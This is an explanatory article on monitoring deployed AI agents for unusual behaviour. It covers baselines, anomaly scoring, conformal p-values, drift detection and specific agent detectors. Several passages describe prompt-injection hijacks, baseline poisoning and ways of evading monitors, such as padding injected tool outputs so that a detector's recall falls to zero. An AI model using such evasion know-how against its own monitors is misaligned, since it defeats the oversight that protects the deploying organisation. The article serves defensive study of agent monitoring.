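# Monitoring deployed AI agents for unusual behaviour: when to flag an input and when to update the model of normal

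## What does the monitor of an AI agent watch, and what does it call normal?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a file system, a code interpreter or an email account. An organisation that deploys an agent can also run a monitor, a second process that reads a record of what the agent received and did and checks whether anything in it needs attention. Many monitors look for departures from a stored description of the agent's normal behaviour. This method is much older than AI agents and comes from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that looks for break-ins by watching networks and user accounts. Much of the evidence about how the method succeeds and fails still comes from that field.

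Normal behaviour changes, however, as users bring new tasks, suppliers change their forms, or the developer swaps in a new model. When an observation doesn't fit the description of normal, the agent may have gone wrong or the description may be out of date. Whoever runs the monitor therefore needs a policy for when to flag an unusual observation to someone and when to revise the description.

### What an agent reads, and what its trace records

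Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as a system built around a large language model (LLM), which reads text and writes text in reply. The system has four abilities: it takes in user instructions and outside data, plans and carries out several actions in sequence, calls external tools and runs code, and updates its state or memory based on the results of its earlier actions. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

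The user's request is therefore only one of the things an agent reads. An LLM cannot reach a weather service or a mailbox directly, so it writes a request for a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, gives an example in which the model's input has three entries: a user's question about the weather in Paris, the model's own earlier call to a weather tool with Paris as its argument, and the tool's answer, rainy and 57°F.

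Messages from other agents and stored memory also enter the same text. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can, in effect, write to the agent, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate says that tool results and memory add greatly to what an attacker can exploit. For instance, an attacker may plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will later fetch (indirect prompt injection). In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) point out that the agent can do what the attacker wants only by calling tools, so evidence of the attack should appear in the record of those calls.

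That record is part of the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs in one session. Abbasi and colleagues write a trace of *m* steps as τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), where each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ) contains the name of a tool, the arguments the agent passed to it, and the observation it returned. Logs used in practice often contain more. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, compares logging systems by whether they also record messages between agents, timing, cost, the plans or reasons an agent wrote down before acting, and the permissions under which it acted.

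OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations such as running a tool, retrieving data or invoking another agent, and has fields for the agent's version and the conversation each step belongs to. OpenTelemetry also defines fields for the arguments and result of each tool call. But the standard is still in development, and recording the model's input messages is optional. A trace can therefore show that an agent called its model, and how much text went in and out, without including the text itself. A monitor can't compare text that wasn't recorded, so Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* requires users of the company's own monitoring service to capture prompts and responses.

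### The model of normal

A hypothetical invoice agent opens the invoices that suppliers email to a company, looks up the matching purchase orders and enters the payments. It makes an average of 100 tool calls a day, with a standard deviation of 10, so on most days it makes between about 90 and 110, but one day it makes 160.

The average and the standard deviation form a very simple *model of normal*, or baseline. This is the monitor's description of expected behaviour, usually learned from past traces. A working baseline covers more than one count. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to first spend two to four weeks collecting measurements on each agent. These include how often the agent selects each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it goes through, how often it escalates a case and how often it completes the task.

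The usual reason for modelling normal behaviour, even when the worry is harmful behaviour, is that normal data are plentiful and anomalies are too few to model accurately. The next anomaly may also take a form that nobody knew of when the model was trained. *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Corizzo and colleagues, 2023) gives this reasoning for fields such as network traffic and industrial plant, not for AI agents.

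An *anomaly score* measures how poorly an observation fits the model of normal. The observation can be a single tool call, a whole session or, as with the invoice agent, a day. The operator chooses a *threshold* θ, and the monitor *flags* an observation, marking it for review or an automatic response, when its score reaches θ. For a trace τ with score f(τ), the condition is f(τ) ≥ θ. The invoice agent's 160 calls are six standard deviations above its average, so almost any threshold on the call count would catch them. In Abbasi and colleagues' set-up, the detector scores a session after it has finished, and a flag sends the session to an analyst. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory as it unfolds and can pause the session. The user then looks at the session and may let the work continue.

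A monitor *absorbs* an observation by adding it to the data it uses to compute the model of normal. If the invoice monitor absorbs the day with 160 calls, the average and the spread go up, and the next such day gets a lower score. A *frozen baseline* absorbs nothing after a chosen date, while an *adaptive baseline* changes as new data arrive. Slides from SRI, a research institute, describe an adaptive baseline in NIDES, an intrusion detection system that watched human computer users. NIDES compared each person's recent activity with a historical profile, which it updated every day, giving older data less weight.

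The reason to adapt is *drift*, a lasting change in the monitored inputs or behaviour, whether legitimate or not. Faber and colleagues give the example of a health monitor whose wearer takes up jogging. A high heart rate is now normal for that person, and the monitor should stop treating it as an anomaly. Similarly, the invoice agent's company may have bought a competitor, in which case 160 calls is now normal for a working day.

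Both frozen and adaptive baselines reproduce any faults in the data from the period they were built on. Abnormal AI, a security company, quotes a warning by NIST, the American standards institute, about "inadvertently including malicious activity within a profile" during training. Faber and colleagues distinguish methods that train only on data known to be normal from methods that train on whatever unlabelled data are available. They report a preference in the literature for the first kind where enough labelled normal data exist. However, someone has to label the data, and an agent in its first month of service does not yet have a record of normal behaviour.

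### Three kinds of monitor

A monitor can also use fixed rules instead of a learned statistical baseline. A person writes down in advance what the agent may or may not do, such as no payments to a bank account less than a week old, or no more than 150 tool calls a day. The SRI slides give more than three login failures as an example of such a rule. *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020), a survey of ways to catch insiders who misuse databases, makes the same distinction between systems that learn normal behaviour by mining past data and systems for which someone specifies it by hand. A hand-written specification also describes normal behaviour, in a sense, but new observations don't change it. If the invoice agent makes 160 calls every day for a year, the limit stays at 150 until a person edits it.

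The third kind of monitor uses a language model to judge the trace. AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues tested, gives an LLM the original request and the steps taken so far, and the LLM judges whether the newest step serves the user's aim or some other one. The LLM receives the names and arguments of the tool calls but not the results, so any instructions that an attacker planted in a result never reach it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes SentinelAgent, which uses an LLM to oversee a graph of what several agents have done.

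Only the learned baseline has a model of normal that new observations can update. An LLM judge plainly carries some notion of ordinary conduct, from its training and from its instructions, but there is no store of past days to which the operator could add today's. The operator can reword the instructions or switch to another model, and either step resembles editing a rule more than absorbing an observation. (If the instructions include a summary of the agent's past behaviour, that summary is a baseline, and everything said about absorbing applies to it.)

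In practice, monitors combine these approaches. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes TraceAegis as checking new traces against templates, much as a rulebook would, but with templates learned from earlier traces. Google Cloud uses several layers of detectors. Statistical and lightweight machine-learning models first pick out sessions that look like outliers, a reasoning-based analysis then gives a verdict on those sessions with a written explanation, and a last layer examines individual tool calls. A session that the first layer does not flag does not go on to the second. The product also reports a score between 0 and 1, which Google Cloud defines as confidence that the session contains a true anomaly, so the score is a verdict rather than a measure of distance from usual behaviour.

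### Unusual and harmful

A learned baseline measures whether behaviour is unusual, but its operator wants to know whether it is harmful. *Survey on Incremental Approaches for Network Anomaly Detection* (2012), which concerns network traffic, describes the field's central premise as the idea that intrusions are a subset of anomalies. Yet the survey also lists all four combinations of intrusive and anomalous, including intrusions that are not anomalous, which contradicts that premise.

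Unusual behaviour can be harmless. Exabeam, a security vendor, lists an AI agent's first use of a tool among the anomalies its product detects. Suppose a company gives its invoice agent a currency converter. The agent's first call to the converter will have no precedent in the baseline, even though the company wanted the agent to use it. Human users can also behave unusually for legitimate reasons. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a healthcare security leader describes an authorised user who logs in several times over three months and then stays away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats the return as suspicious will flag someone who is doing their job. When review finds the flagged behaviour acceptable, the flag was a *false alarm*, even though the behaviour was unusual.

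A flag can be useful even when no attacker is involved. *Securing Your Transactions* (2012), a study of anomalies in XML, a text format for exchanging data, attributes many of them to user mistakes, application errors and communication errors. It argues for detecting these as well as attacks because either can disrupt the system that processes the document. The invoice agent's 160 calls might come from repeatedly retrying a broken connection, which the company would still want to know about.

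The opposite case is worse because nothing draws attention to it. Suppose the invoice agent has paid one forged invoice every working day since its first week. It makes its usual 100 calls, give or take 10, and the forgery is part of the baseline. Harmful behaviour that the monitor does not flag is a *miss*, and no threshold on the call count will catch this one. The SRI slides describe the same problem with people who abuse access they legitimately hold: "For misfeasers, abuse is 'normal'". The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example for AI agents. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity.

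Counts of an agent's actions often lack the information needed to tell good cases from bad. A log entry shows that the agent opened a file, but only the assignment can show whether it had a reason to. Help Net Security observes that a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the assignment. Many of the security staff in the survey it reports doubt their organisation's ability to set a baseline for agents at all, which is unsurprising when so much depends on the task.

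### Flagging and absorbing

Each observation, then, calls for two yes-or-no decisions: whether to flag it, and whether to absorb it. Neither answer fixes the other, which leaves four combinations. For the invoice agent's day of 160 calls they come to this:

| | Absorb | Do not absorb |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | Someone reviews the day, and it counts towards the new average | Someone reviews the day, and the baseline stays at 100 and 10 |
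| **Do not flag** | Nobody reviews the day, and it counts towards the new average | Nobody reviews the day, and the baseline stays at 100 and 10 |

Each of the four combinations of flagging and updating has its uses. If a supplier's new website requires two calls instead of one, the company will want the monitor to flag the change and update the baseline. The monitor should flag a suspected hijack but keep it out of the baseline. It can add an uneventful day of 104 calls to the baseline without flagging it. People tend to overlook the fourth combination, which is to do neither. If the finance department has announced a one-time clearance of old invoices, that day needs no review, and it should stay out of the baseline because it doesn't help predict later days.

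The update rule can tie the decision to flag an observation to the decision to update the model of normal. A frozen baseline never updates, while an adaptive baseline that absorbs everything always does, even with data from days it has just flagged. A *gated update* absorbs only the observations that the current model classifies as normal, so it excludes everything the monitor flags. Each rule therefore makes two of the four combinations of flagging and updating impossible. If the invoice agent keeps making 160 calls a day, a gated monitor with a threshold below 160 flags every day and never adjusts. A monitor that absorbs everything eventually stops flagging, whether the extra calls come from a new supplier or a thief.

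## How does a monitor measure how unusual something is?

The anomaly score for the invoice agent's day of 160 calls determines whether a monitor flags that day and whether a gated update keeps it out of the baseline. The simplest score is z = |x − μ| / σ, where x is the new count, μ is the average of past counts and σ is their standard deviation. It measures how many standard deviations the new count is from the average, which is six for that day.

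A single count leaves out most of what an agent does, so monitors also score many counts together, or turn text into numbers and score those. A neural network can convert a passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If the operator runs the agent's model on its own machines, the monitor can also read the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally to produce its next word.

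### Distance from past behaviour

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) apply the standard-deviation score to activations. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of each activation across a set of trusted (successful) runs. For each step of a new run, they measure how many standard deviations each activation is from its mean, and the root mean square of these distances is the step's score. The run's score is its highest step score, and the threshold is the level that 10% of trusted runs exceed.

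The method was meant to detect silent failures, not attacks. In a silent failure, a customer-service agent stops before finishing its task but reports no error. On 660 runs, of which 64 were successes, the method reached an AUROC of 0.787. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

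This calculation treats each measurement separately, although many measurements rise and fall together. Suppose the invoice agent processes an average of 50 invoices a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between invoices and tool calls is 0.9. A day with 110 calls and 55 invoices is one standard deviation above average on both, which is normal for a slightly busy day. A day with 110 calls and 45 invoices is also one standard deviation from average on both, but the agent is making more calls than usual to process fewer invoices. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. For a list of measurements x with means μ and covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the measurements vary, singly and in pairs), the distance is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). It is about 1.0 for the first day and about 4.5 for the second.

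Both methods measure from a central point, which works badly when normal behaviour forms several clusters. If the agent makes about 100 calls on ordinary days and 200 at the end of the month, a day with 150 calls may be close to the overall average but unlike any day on record. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to the most similar stored examples. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) describes a system that uses such a score to check the identity of human users, not AI agents, from their logs. The system reduces each snapshot of a user's activity to three numbers and averages the distance to the five nearest normal snapshots. The threshold is set so that 99.9% of the normal training snapshots fall within it. A snapshot can exceed the threshold even if none of its three numbers is extreme, as with the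 day of 110 calls and 45 invoices.

The choice of method also affects how quickly the monitor adjusts when new days are added to its model of normal. Suppose the invoice monitor has 100 past days on file and adds five days of 160 calls. The average rises to about 103 and the standard deviation to about 16, so a sixth such day still scores 3.6. A five-nearest-neighbour monitor gives the sixth day a score of zero, because it now has five exact matches. Nearest-neighbour scoring therefore adjusts quickly to repeated behaviour, whether it is a new kind of legitimate work or an attack.

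### Probability of a sequence

Counts and averages ignore the order of an agent's actions. An invoice agent that pays first and looks up the purchase order afterwards makes the same calls as one that does things properly. To take order into account, a monitor can estimate from past traces how likely each call is to follow the one before it. The probability of a whole sequence is then

P(a₁, …, aₘ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₘ | aₘ₋₁),

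where P(a₂ | a₁) is the probability of call a₂ straight after call a₁. This is a *Markov chain*. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits one to the traces of LLM agents, with success and failure as its end states, though its purpose is to estimate how reliable an agent is and not to flag sessions.

Suppose that after opening an invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order 98% of the time and goes straight to payment 1% of the time. After a look-up, it goes to payment 95% of the time. The usual route from invoice to payment has probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93, while the shortcut has probability 0.01. Long sequences get low probabilities merely because they have more steps to multiply, so a monitor usually averages the negative logarithms of the step probabilities. The usual route then scores 0.04 and the shortcut 4.6.

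Averaging can hide a single bizarre step, which hardly changes the result in a session of a hundred. Scoring a session by its most unusual step, as Naagarajan and Streif do, avoids this but gives long sessions more chances to score high. A simple chain also uses only the previous call to judge the next one, so it can't detect that the agent already paid the same invoice thirty steps earlier. The first call to a new tool, such as the currency converter, has an estimated probability of zero and an infinite score unless the designer reserves some probability for calls that have never occurred.

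A neural network trained to predict the next log entry can use much more of the preceding context. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), which concerns logs from vehicle electronics, tests two ways of turning such predictions into flags. The first flags an entry that is not among the model's k most likely candidates. The second flags an entry if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicted it, is above a fixed limit.

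### Conformal p-values

A distance of 4.5 and an average negative logarithm of 4.6 have no common scale, and neither number indicates how often normal behaviour would score as high. *Conformal p-values* supply that information for any scoring method. The operator sets aside n reference sessions that are known to be normal, scores them, and compares the new session's score with theirs:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

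If there are 999 reference sessions and 4 of them score at least as high as the new one, p = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the new session as a member of the group. Otherwise, a session that outscored every reference session would get p = 0, which would imply that no normal session could ever score so high, and 999 examples can't establish that. With the added 1s, the smallest possible value here is 1/1,000.

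*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the guarantee for this number, though in the paper low scores indicate outliers. If the new session is normal, the chance that p is at or below any chosen level t is at most t. A monitor that flags whenever p ≤ 0.005 will therefore raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of normal sessions, on average. The guarantee holds even if the scoring method is useless, but the monitor would then catch very few attacks. The value of p is roughly the share of normal sessions that would look at least as unusual as this one, not the probability that the session is harmless.

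The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the new session is normal and someone shuffled it in with the 999 reference sessions, nothing about their scores would help an observer pick it out. The new session is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 5/1,000 chance of being in the top five. Independent sessions from one unchanging source meet this assumption. Drift may break it when the reference sessions are from March and the new ones are from October, and the monitor may then flag far more than 0.5% of normal sessions. A long run of low p-values can be a sign of lasting change. The assumption also fails if the agent's earlier outputs alter its later inputs.

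The reference sessions must be separate from those used to fit the scoring method. The method tends to give low scores to sessions it was fitted to, so any new session would look unusual by comparison. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal methods to LLM agents, describes the standard remedy of fitting the score on one part of the normal data and calculating p-values from the rest.

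Attacks hidden among the reference sessions can make the monitor miss new attacks. If 10 of the 999 reference sessions are undetected attacks with very high scores, a new attack that scores just below them gets a p-value of at least 11/1,000, so a threshold of 0.005 will miss it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that contamination usually makes p-values too high. But if the hidden outliers score lower than normal sessions, false alarms can rise above the promised rate.

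Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average over all the reference sets an operator might have collected, whereas a real operator has only one. With 999 reference sessions and a cut-off of 0.005, the true false-alarm rate lies between about 0.16% and 1.0% for 95% of reference sets, or about 16 to 100 false alarms per 10,000 normal sessions. They offer a corrected p-value whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of reference sets, but it misses more unusual sessions.

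A monitor also computes all its p-values using the same reference sessions, so if those sessions are unrepresentative by chance, all the p-values are distorted together. This matters if the operator pools a week's p-values to test whether anything was wrong. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling, gives a false alarm about 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when new sessions outnumber reference sessions three to one and both numbers are large.

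### TraceAegis and TrajAD

Two recent detectors for AI agents differ in what they treat as normal. Both output a label, normal or anomalous, instead of a graded score.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the order in which an agent calls its tools and the conditions under which it makes each call. It was tested on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent calls one tool to get a list of symptom keywords and a second to recommend departments, then fetches a checklist from each recommended department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may fetch the orthopaedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one. TraceAegis infers from past benign traces which calls can come in either order and which must come first, and splits each trace into short units, one for each department. A language model then summarises similar units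 as a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new trace as anomalous if one of its units has an unfamiliar order of calls, or if the language model finds that the trace doesn't meet the rule's conditions. Further traces can add permitted orders but never remove one, so if an attack gets into the training data, its order of calls stays permitted.

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 benign traces and 300 anomalous ones for the clinic agent and a second agent that submits purchase requests. In half of the anomalous traces, the agent makes calls in an unfamiliar order. The researchers produced these by giving the agent improper requests, such as a search for sensitive files, or by putting malicious instructions in a tool's answer. In the other half, the order is familiar but the result is wrong, as when the recommendation tool sends a patient with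 back pain to psychiatry.

With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the clinic anomalies and 93.3% of the purchasing ones. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 96.7% and 93.0%. Liu and colleagues don't state a false-alarm rate, but their figures imply about 300 benign test traces for each agent and false-alarm rates of roughly 3% and 7%. DeepSeek-V3 without the learned rules caught only 77.7% and 75.7%, with a similar number of false alarms, so the model of normal made a large difference. The choice of language model also mattered. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis caught 93.3% of the clinic anomalies but raised false alarms on about 36% of the benign traces. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 disrupted sequences that an internal team had planted, but the researchers report no false-alarm count.

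*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on labelled examples of good and bad traces. It keeps no record of one agent's past behaviour, so it is closer to an LLM judge than to a learned baseline. Its normal examples are expert demonstrations of mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and household-style tasks, which a second model checked for sound reasoning. To make an anomaly, the researchers altered one step of a demonstration and had a language model write the remaining steps. The anomalies do not include attacks, only procedural errors such as faulty reasoning, a pointless loop, or continuing after a signal that the task was finished.

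The resulting dataset has 63,484 traces, half of them anomalous, and the researchers kept 10% for testing. TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall, the share of anomalies caught, of 82.5%. The same model without the special training had a precision of 79.1% and a recall of 69.0%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate either. If their precision and recall refer to the anomalous traces, the rate is about 17%, although their F1 score, which combines the two measures, isn't quite consistent with that assumption.

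### What synthetic anomalies leave untested

Anomalies made up half the test set in both studies. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, where the share ranged from 16% to 86%, and no evaluation tested more than one share. Anomalies will probably be much rarer in deployment. If 2% of the clinic agent's sessions were anomalous, about 63% of TraceAegis's flags would be false alarms, based on its best result.

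The way researchers make test anomalies can also favour the detector. TraceAegis learns rules that connect symptoms to departments, and half its test anomalies break either that connection or its equivalent in purchasing. An agent that pays one forged invoice a day in the usual way would break no such rule, and the test includes no such case.

A detector may learn to recognise how the researchers wrote the data. Abbasi and colleagues found this in AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent traces. The text "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training traces but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, for reasons unrelated to hijacking. A detector that read the traces' text separated attacked from unattacked traces almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The same detector scored only 0.520 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs.

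TrajAD could have a similar weakness, because a language model wrote the end of every anomalous trace, while the normal traces are original demonstrations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a version on household-style tasks excluded from its training, and it detected anomalies almost as well as a version trained on those tasks. This is good evidence that TrajAD doesn't depend on the subject matter. But the same procedure produced the anomalies in the new tasks, so TrajAD may still be recognising the procedure.

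Of the eleven audited evaluations, only that of a detector called Praetor included attackers who adapt to the monitor. In both the TraceAegis and TrajAD studies, what counts as normal stays the same throughout, so neither can show when a monitor should update its baseline.

### Compared with which sessions?

Liu, Ruan and colleagues give an example of a trace whose order of calls is familiar but which is still wrong. The clinic agent gets the symptom keywords, asks for a recommendation and fetches the checklist for ear, nose and throat (ENT). This is ordinary for a patient with a sore throat and odd for one with foot pain. Suppose the monitor scores a session by how rare its department is within a reference group. With invented counts, the same three calls could get these p-values:

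| Reference group | Reference sessions | Scores at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 999 | 299 | 0.300 |
| Patients with a sore throat | 199 | 199 | 1.000 |
| Patients with foot pain | 199 | 0 | 0.005 |

A monitor that pools all patients will never flag the foot-pain session, because many patients visit ENT. The operator must also choose whether to pool agents and users or model them separately. A midnight payment run may be routine for one agent but unheard of for another, and a request for salary data may be normal from the payroll office but strange from the warehouse.

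Naagarajan and Streif found that the direction of a signal can depend on the task. Their agents worked for either an airline or a shop. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, and transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.740. Failed shop runs were slightly shorter, and the same measure gave 0.456. Flagging long sessions would therefore have helped at the airline but done slightly worse than guessing at the shop. They also report that a reference stops working when the agent changes, and recommend calibrating each deployment separately and rechecking the calibration periodically.

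Groups can be even finer, such as the individual fields of a tool call. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) compares controlling the error rate separately for each field with controlling an overall rate across an agent's tool calls. The researchers set thresholds on three of AgentDojo's four task suites and tested them on the fourth, which had different tools. Separate control stayed within a 2% limit in all 24 combinations of model and suite, while overall control did so in 12.

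Narrow groups can easily have too few reference sessions, though. If 999 reference sessions come from 40 users, each user has about 25, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or about 0.04. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.005 would then never flag anyone, because a p-value that low requires at least 199 reference sessions in the group. One compromise is to compare a session with those of similar users or agents. *ProvAgent* (2026), which concerns attacks on computers rather than AI agents, compares a suspicious item both with its closest match on record and with harmless items of the same type. It instructs the language model making the comparison that a difference from the closest match is not enough to call something an anomaly.

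### Which features?

The operator also chooses what to measure, and a poor choice can make a sensible scoring method useless. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues stopped TraceAegis from dividing traces into units, its accuracy with one language model fell from 94.7% to 42.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on their evenly split test set.

A feature may also measure something other than the agent. Naagarajan and Streif compared each run's text embedding with the average embedding of trusted runs. The AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did, although the agent generated its replies in the same way. The score based on activations hardly changed, but an operator that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see the activations.

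Tool names are informative and easy to record, but they stop being useful when the tools change. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on labelled attacks, then hid a growing share of the tool names from them. One detector used the sequence of calls, and its false alarms rose from 4.5% of unattacked traces to 73.7% once every tool was unfamiliar. Its training data had contained no unknown tools, so its response to them was essentially arbitrary. When the researchers randomly replaced 20% of the tool names with an "unknown" marker during training, false alarms stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

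The attacker directly controls some of the features a monitor measures. Several of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied on the length of tool outputs, which were shorter in AgentDrift's attacked traces. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each output containing an injected instruction, the sequence detector's recall fell from 68.2% to zero. They did not test whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent.

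## Can a monitor tell a one-off oddity from a lasting change?

One Monday, the invoice agent makes 160 calls instead of its usual 100. The company may have bought a competitor whose suppliers now send their invoices to the same mailbox. Or an attacker may be sending forged invoices and have planted matching purchase orders, so the agent looks up the orders and pays as usual. In both cases the monitor records about 60% more of every kind of call.

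A few more days of data will usually show whether the extra calls continue, but may never show whether they are acceptable. Most methods for detecting change aren't designed to assess that.

### The identification problem

Statisticians call a fact *identifiable* from some data if the data would tend to look different had the fact been otherwise. Suppose a legitimate expansion (L) and a compromise (C) produce each possible trace x with the same probability. A flagging rule depends only on x, so

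P(flag | C) = P(flag | L).

A monitor that flags 90% of these compromises therefore also flags 90% of these expansions. A better anomaly score wouldn't help, because the monitor calculates every score from the same traces. A longer record wouldn't help either if it also looks the same in both cases. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

P(C | x) / P(L | x) = P(C) / P(L) × P(x | C) / P(x | L).

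The last ratio is 1, so the trace does not change the odds. If 1 in 50 such jumps is an attack, the chance of an attack is still 1 in 50 after the monitor has read the trace.

In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), Park, Chiang and Milani describe a related difficulty, which they call drift-anomaly ambiguity, in measurements taken over time, such as heart recordings and traffic counts. While one normal pattern replaces another, the data briefly resemble a mixture of both, which can look like a fault. Repeated faults can also be regular enough to look like the start of a new normal pattern. Park and colleagues consider this ambiguity inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together.

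The argument assumes that the two cases look exactly alike, and in practice they often won't. Suppose the monitor also records how old each supplier's bank account is. If accounts less than a week old turn up in 40% of attacks but only 2% of expansions, finding one multiplies the odds of an attack by 20, which raises the probability from 1 in 50 to about 29%. So the identification problem depends on what the monitor records, and a better record can reduce it. But the operator needs another source for the 40% and 2% figures, because this agent's unlabelled traces don't contain them. An attacker who knows about the check can also evade it by opening the accounts a month early.

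### Persistence, recurrence and known causes

If an agent that normally makes 100 calls a day makes 160 on Monday and 100 on Tuesday, Monday was a one-off. If it makes 160 every day for two weeks, its behaviour has probably changed for good. But the fact that a change lasts is poor evidence that it is harmless. A thief whose forged invoices get paid will send more, while a one-time clearance of old invoices is harmless and lasts a day. Waiting two weeks to see whether the change lasts also lets the thief collect payments during that time.

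Recurrence is more useful if someone reviewed an earlier occurrence. If the agent makes 200 calls at the end of every month, and a reviewer found in March that they came from the monthly payment run, the operator has some reason to accept similar calls at the end of April. If nobody has ever checked, the pattern shows only that the cause is regular, which could also be true of fraud.

Knowing about an event outside the traces can help explain a change when the traces alone can't. Suppose a change record shows that the developer replaced the agent's model on Sunday night. This makes a harmless explanation more likely, and the operator can test it by checking whether the change started on Monday and also affected other agents that use the same model. The upgrade might well alter how many calls the agent makes per invoice, but it wouldn't readily explain a 60% rise in invoices. Even if the change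 fits the upgrade, an attack on the same night may have caused it. The new model may also be worse than the old one. If it skips the purchase-order look-up, that is still unacceptable even though the upgrade explains it.

### CUSUM

Several methods can at least separate a passing oddity from a lasting change, and they do it by accumulating evidence over time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, and Wette and Heinrichs (2024), in *OML-AD*, call it the most common basis for detecting changes as data arrive. For each day t, the monitor calculates

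S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k),

starting from S(0) = 0, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Here z(t) is the usual standard-deviation score, but with a minus sign for days below the average. The allowance k makes the sum sink back towards zero on ordinary days. To catch falls as well as rises, the monitor keeps a second sum with the sign of z reversed.

Suppose the invoice agent's average rises from 100 calls to 110, an increase of one standard deviation, and ignore the usual day-to-day variation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each day and first exceeds the limit on day 11, when it reaches 5.5. A monitor that checked each day separately with a threshold of three standard deviations would never flag this change.

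Real counts vary, so the sum will sometimes exceed 5 by chance. If the daily scores are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives an average of about 940 days before a false alarm and about 10 days to detect the one-standard-deviation shift. A weekly cycle in the agent's work would violate the independence assumption.

The basic formula is bad at ignoring one-off oddities. A single day of 160 calls has z = 6, which takes the sum to 5.5 and raises an alarm at once. The designer can prevent this by capping z, for example at 3. The sum then behaves as follows, again without day-to-day variation:

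| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 calls on day 1, then 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 160 calls from day 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 (alarm) | alarm already raised |
| 110 calls from day 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

With the cap, a lasting jump to 160 takes three days to raise an alarm instead of one. CUSUM also tends to miss changes smaller than k. For example, an agent could forge four payments a day by making four extra calls. In that case z is 0.4 and, without noise, the sum stays at zero.

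### ADWIN and continuous learning

CUSUM needs a fixed average to compare with. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, instead compares recent data with older data. It keeps a window of past values and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. The window grows until the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, and then ADWIN drops the older part.

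As a simplified example, suppose the monitor drops the older part of its record when the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than three standard errors. For n₀ older days and n₁ newer ones, the standard error is σ√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where σ is the standard deviation of daily calls. Suppose σ is 10 and the agent averages 100 calls a day for 60 days, then 110. After ten days at the new level, the limit is 10.2 calls, so the monitor keeps the older days because the difference is only 10. After eleven, the limit is 9.8, so the monitor drops the 60 older days and its average becomes 110. ADWIN calculates its limit differently and allows for the many splits it tries.

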